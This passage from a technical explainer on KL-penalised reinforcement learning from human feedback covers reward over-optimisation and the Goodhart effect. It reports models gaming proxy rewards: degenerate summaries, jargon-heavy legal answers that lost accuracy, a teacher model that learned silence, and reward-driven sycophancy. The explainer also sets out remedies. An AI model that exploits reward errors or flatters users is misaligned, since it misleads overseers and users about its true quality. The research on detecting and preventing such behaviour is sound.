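When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the results depended on the base model. Llama's average over several attempts fell from 55.1 to 54.4 with the forward KL and to 51.8 with GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 65.4 to 70.7 with the Jensen–Shannon penalty, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 56.7 to 53.3.

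The comparison with reverse KL changes the divergence, the choice of prompts and the source of the samples at once. Another run removes the difference in prompts by applying both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon penalty to the whole training set. With 16 attempts, it scored 76.6 on Bird, above the base model, and 90.3 on Spider. Its greedy score on Bird was 57.4, lower than GRPO's, so it traded single-answer accuracy for the extra coverage.

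## When the reward is wrong

A reward model only estimates what people want, and even an automatic check can pass a bad output. Fine-tuning may then keep raising the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### True value plus error

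Write the measured reward as r(x) = v(x) + e(x), where v is an output's true value and e is the error. The tilted distribution is then

p_β(x) = p(x) exp(v(x)/β) exp(e(x)/β) / Z

so the tilt favours overrated outputs just as strongly as good ones. If v and e are independent under the base model, the average of exp(e/β) appears in both the numerator and Z, and cancels when we compute the average true value:

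E_{p_β}[v] = E_p[ v exp(v/β) ] / E_p[ exp(v/β) ]

At a given β, independent error therefore does not reduce true value, provided Z is finite. If v is normal with standard deviation σ_v, its average rises by σ_v²/β, just as it would under a perfect reward.

The harm shows up in the KL divergence, because the model also moves toward outputs with lucky errors. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ_e, the Gaussian formulas from the five-output section give

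true gain = σ_v² / √(σ_v² + σ_e²) × √( 2 KL(p_β || p) )

When both standard deviations are 1, a divergence of 2 nats gives a true gain of 1.41, compared with 2 under a perfect reward. The measured gain is 2.83, half of which is error.

In this model, true value never falls. By the covariance formula from the same section, its rate of change as the tilt strengthens is Var(v) + Cov(v, e) under the current tilted model. True value therefore falls only when Cov(v, e) is negative and larger in magnitude than Var(v). For true value to rise first and fall later, the relation between error and value has to change as the tilt strengthens.

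A single badly overrated reply is enough. Suppose reply E in the five-reply model still has a measured reward of 4, but its true value is 0:

| | Base model | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average measured reward | 0.76 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 2.40 | 3.92 |
| Average true value | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 0.21 |

Under the base model, the error affects only 1% of replies, and the correlation between measured reward and true value is 0.90. A developer who checked the reward on ordinary outputs would probably be satisfied with it.

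### Heavy-tailed errors

The cancellation above requires a finite Z. If the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no maximum. A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(kt) P(r > t) grows without limit for every positive k.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty gives almost no protection when the reward is heavy-tailed. For any such reward with a finite mean, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. They construct such a model by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of outputs with reward above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward.

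Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1:

| Threshold t | Base probability above t | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 150 | 0.003 |

If rewards were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of 150 nats. The model in the second row behaves like the base model 99.999% of the time, so it can hardly be more useful. If true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise its average by at most 0.024. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which measured reward is enormous but there is no real gain.

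The result requires the measured reward to be heavy-tailed and true value to be light-tailed, but the error need not be independent of value. It carries over to language models because a reply's reward depends only on the finished text. However, it shows only that such models exist, not that training produces them. A training run cannot reinforce an output it has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of sampling, unless it reaches that output through smaller steps. A real language model also has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are heavy-tailed only in the sense that they follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values.

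For the opposite case, Kwa and colleagues prove that average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper bound. (Their definition of light tails includes the exponential distribution, for which Z is infinite at small β, so the theorem needs thinner tails than that.) The result can fail without independence. In one of their examples, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of true value, but its standard deviation is 2 for outputs with a value between −1 and 1, and zero for the rest. Large positive errors therefore occur only among mediocre outputs. At β = 0.5, a perfect reward would raise average true value by 2, while this one raises it by about 0.49. As β falls further, the average approaches 1 and goes no higher.

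Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for token strings that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

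So these two reward models do not seem vulnerable to the exploit in the theorem. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. If they are, the declines in true quality that other researchers have measured need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and value are dependent.

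### Measurements of over-optimisation

In a classic 2020 experiment at OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models against an early reward model at a range of values of β, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. The most heavily optimised models wrote in one strange style whatever the post was about. For a post about a broken fridge, one produced "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

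Rewards that are not learned can have this weakness too. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to maximise ROUGE, a standard score based on word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter model as the true reward and used the model to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

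Gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves were:

| Method | Gain in gold reward | Value of d at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d (a − b d) | a / (2b) |
| Reinforcement learning | d (a − b log d) | exp(a/b − 1) |

They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the initial model, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

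The Gaussian model explains the part of these curves that is linear in d, where independent error wastes a fixed share of the optimisation, but it cannot explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

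Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier. Penalised training therefore got closer to the frontier described earlier, the best measured reward for each divergence, but the extra reward was error. This is their most awkward finding for the KL-regularised objective. They warn that it could be sensitive to training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

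Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers rated their models best at β of around 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly at β = 0 and β = 2. This is consistent with the result of Gao and colleagues, because Ouyang and colleagues did not compare models at the same divergence. A well-chosen penalty can be useful in practice even if stopping training at the right moment would work as well.

Later work has reproduced the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. Correcting for length did not prevent it either.

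Aouad and colleagues revised the scaling laws in 2026 to include the amount of preference data. In their model of independent, normally distributed true values, the developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. They prove that

true gain ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit K is the Gaussian law again. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log n) above average, so data help very slowly. If data are the limit, doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons. A KL budget beyond about log(pM) cannot add true value, but it leaves more room to exploit errors.

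The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and raised M from 600 to 300,000. They tested best-of-N and an approximate tilt, which reweighted 8,192 sampled replies per prompt. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N, a formula with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M. A formula with log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence that the peak gain grows slowly with M is much stronger than the evidence for √(log M) in particular. The experiments did not include training a language model against the proxies, and 8,192 samples allow a KL divergence of at most about 9 nats.

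*Better Call Reward* describes a recent failure in actual training, on legal reasoning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO with a proxy reward and measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions early in the run:

| Training step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

By the end of training, answers were longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon, while accuracy on a larger test set had fallen by 43 percentage points. The tiny KL values are probably averages per token. Pinsker's inequality limits how far any probability can change at a given KL divergence. If the values were for whole answers, and the test answers were sampled from the model in the ordinary way, accuracy could have changed by only about 8 points between steps 15 and 45. A developer who mistakes a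 per-token average for the total divergence will badly underestimate how much the model has changed.

### Closeness to a model that imitates people

When the base model imitates people, the KL penalty is also meant to stop the fine-tuned model from doing things that people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to the base model does not guarantee this.

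For example, people might never take some action that the base model takes 1% of the time because its predictions of their behaviour are uncertain. The divergence of people's behaviour from the base model is only 0.01 nats, so the base model imitates people well. A fine-tuned model that also takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from people's behaviour.

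Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Bayesian inference over every computable hypothesis about how people act, giving more weight to hypotheses that take less code to write down. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then switches to seeking reward. The two can't be distinguished using data from before the event. If the switch takes Δ extra bits of code, the imitator must give the second program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Making the switch therefore adds at most about 0.69Δ nats to a fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the imitator, however carefully the people in the training data behaved.

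More data barely helps, because new events that are simple to describe keep occurring. The argument becomes a safety concern if we also assume that near-maximal reward requires harmful conduct and that the agent is capable enough to find that conduct. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of ideal imitator cannot be computed, so no real system is one.

Their experiment tests whether a real model can switch to simple, unhuman behaviour with only a small KL divergence from its base model. Mixtral, an open language model, played a student, and a fine-tuned version played the teacher. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, which a classifier scored from 0 to 1. Instead of a KL penalty, the teacher had a fixed limit on its total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then also said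 nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which silence was the likely continuation even for the base model. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less consistently.

GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. A 10-nat budget is enough to make a behaviour routine even if the base model shows it only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence.

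The experiment supports the claim that a model can change its behaviour lastingly while incurring a KL penalty only once. It does not show that such changes are dangerous, and the reward was unusually easy to exploit.

"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes changing the base model while keeping the KL constraint. Its "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true account of human behaviour is among those hypotheses, the imitator gives zero probability to anything people would never do, and so does any policy with a finite KL divergence from it. Nobody yet knows how to build an efficient version, so the proposal remains theoretical. The paper does not recommend replacing KL with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two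 models assign to any event. Under that constraint, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the base model imitates people perfectly.

### Traits that grow with the reward

Reward errors are often systematic, and the covariance formula implies that the tilt amplifies any trait that is positively correlated with reward. Shapira and colleagues traced sycophancy from human preference comparisons through the reward model to the fine-tuned model.

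Some preference data pairs a reply that endorses a user's false belief with one that corrects it. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favours the agreeing replies on average exactly when the average log-odds of people choosing them are positive. This average can be negative even if people usually choose the agreeing reply in most pairs. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative.

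To measure how often reward models favour sycophantic replies, Shapira and colleagues took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the prompts. The model had been instructed to agree or to correct, so these replies may not be typical of what a base model writes. In a second test with ordinary samples, sycophancy under best-of-N sampling increased with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the one it started from.

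They derive the smallest correction that stops the tilt from amplifying the trait, a fixed penalty on every agreeing reply:

penalty = β log( average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies / average of exp(r/β) over other replies )

with both averages under the base model, and no penalty if the result is negative. In the earlier example, replies A and E flatter the user. At β = 0.25 the penalty is 0.63, which brings flattery's share down from 93% to the base model's 51%. Average reward falls from 3.92 to 3.48, because E is also the highest-scoring reply.

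Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The correction needs a program that detects agreement, and a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Evidence for the remedies

**Ensembles.** One way to handle reward errors is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three rules: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. A single model that badly overrates a reply can make the average too high, but the lowest score avoids this problem as long as at least one model does not badly overrate the reply.

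In the Gaussian example at 2 nats, averaging over many reward models with independent errors would raise the true gain from 1.41 toward 2. If the reward models share half of their error variance, the gain cannot exceed 1.63. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that using an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the generative model that is optimal for the biased average reward. This matches the experiments in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023). Ensembles reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members had been pretrained separately, but some exploits survived because every member made similar mistakes.

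**Bounded rewards.** Bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most √(K/2). *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes the difference between a reply's score and a reference reply's score through the logistic function, and averages over several references. The result is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the reply to the references, similar to the win rate in IPO. This keeps the outputs in the same order, so it cannot correct a reward that ranks a bad reply first. In the faulty five-reply example, the model would still end up giving only reply E as β approaches zero.

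Bounding the reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped profits, which would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. The bound must also apply to each output. If developers bound only the average reward, a model can reach the bound through a few extreme outputs, and the KL penalty then favours leaving everything else unchanged.

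**Other divergences.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which weights large increases in probability more heavily. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average of q(x)/p(x) under q. In the heavy-tailed example, the two models with a gain of 15 have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats, but Rényi divergences of 11.5 and 18.4, so moving further into the tail now increases the penalty instead of reducing it. Zhang and colleagues prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits the reward for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, higher-order penalties also kept measured and gold rewards closer together than KL did. They created the heavy tails and token-level attacks for these tests, so the results do not show how much the change would help with ordinary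 reward models.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence from χPO (the average of q(x)/p(x) under q, minus 1). Let ρ be the correlation between measured reward and true value under the base model. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, with both gains in units of their own standard deviations,

true gain ≥ ρ × measured gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

For the faulty five-reply reward, ρ is 0.90. At β = 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.42 in the original units, and the actual gain is 0.72. At β = 0.25, it does not guarantee a gain, and the true value falls. Because the measured gain is at most √χ², the bound is useful only if ρ is above about 0.71. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, describes a penalty that grows as the correlation weakens.

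For agents that act over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there, rather than only to its choice of actions. This gave higher true reward in every environment tested, and a chi-squared penalty often did better than a KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that stopping training early, at the right divergence, works as well as a KL penalty, at least in their setting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that true performance rises and then falls as selection at sampling time gets stronger, along with an algorithm that searches for the turning point. The measured reward keeps rising past that point, so developers need fresh human judgements or other evidence of true quality to locate it.

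**Retraining the reward model.** Fresh judgements can also improve the reward. If k rounds of training each start with a new reward model and cover an equal share of d, Gao and colleagues estimate that the final gold reward increases by b d log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which they did not test. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects and retrains the reward model as the language model's outputs change. Tuning β improved the gold score of ordinary PPO, but the retrained reward models gave a higher peak score and more gold reward at a given KL divergence.
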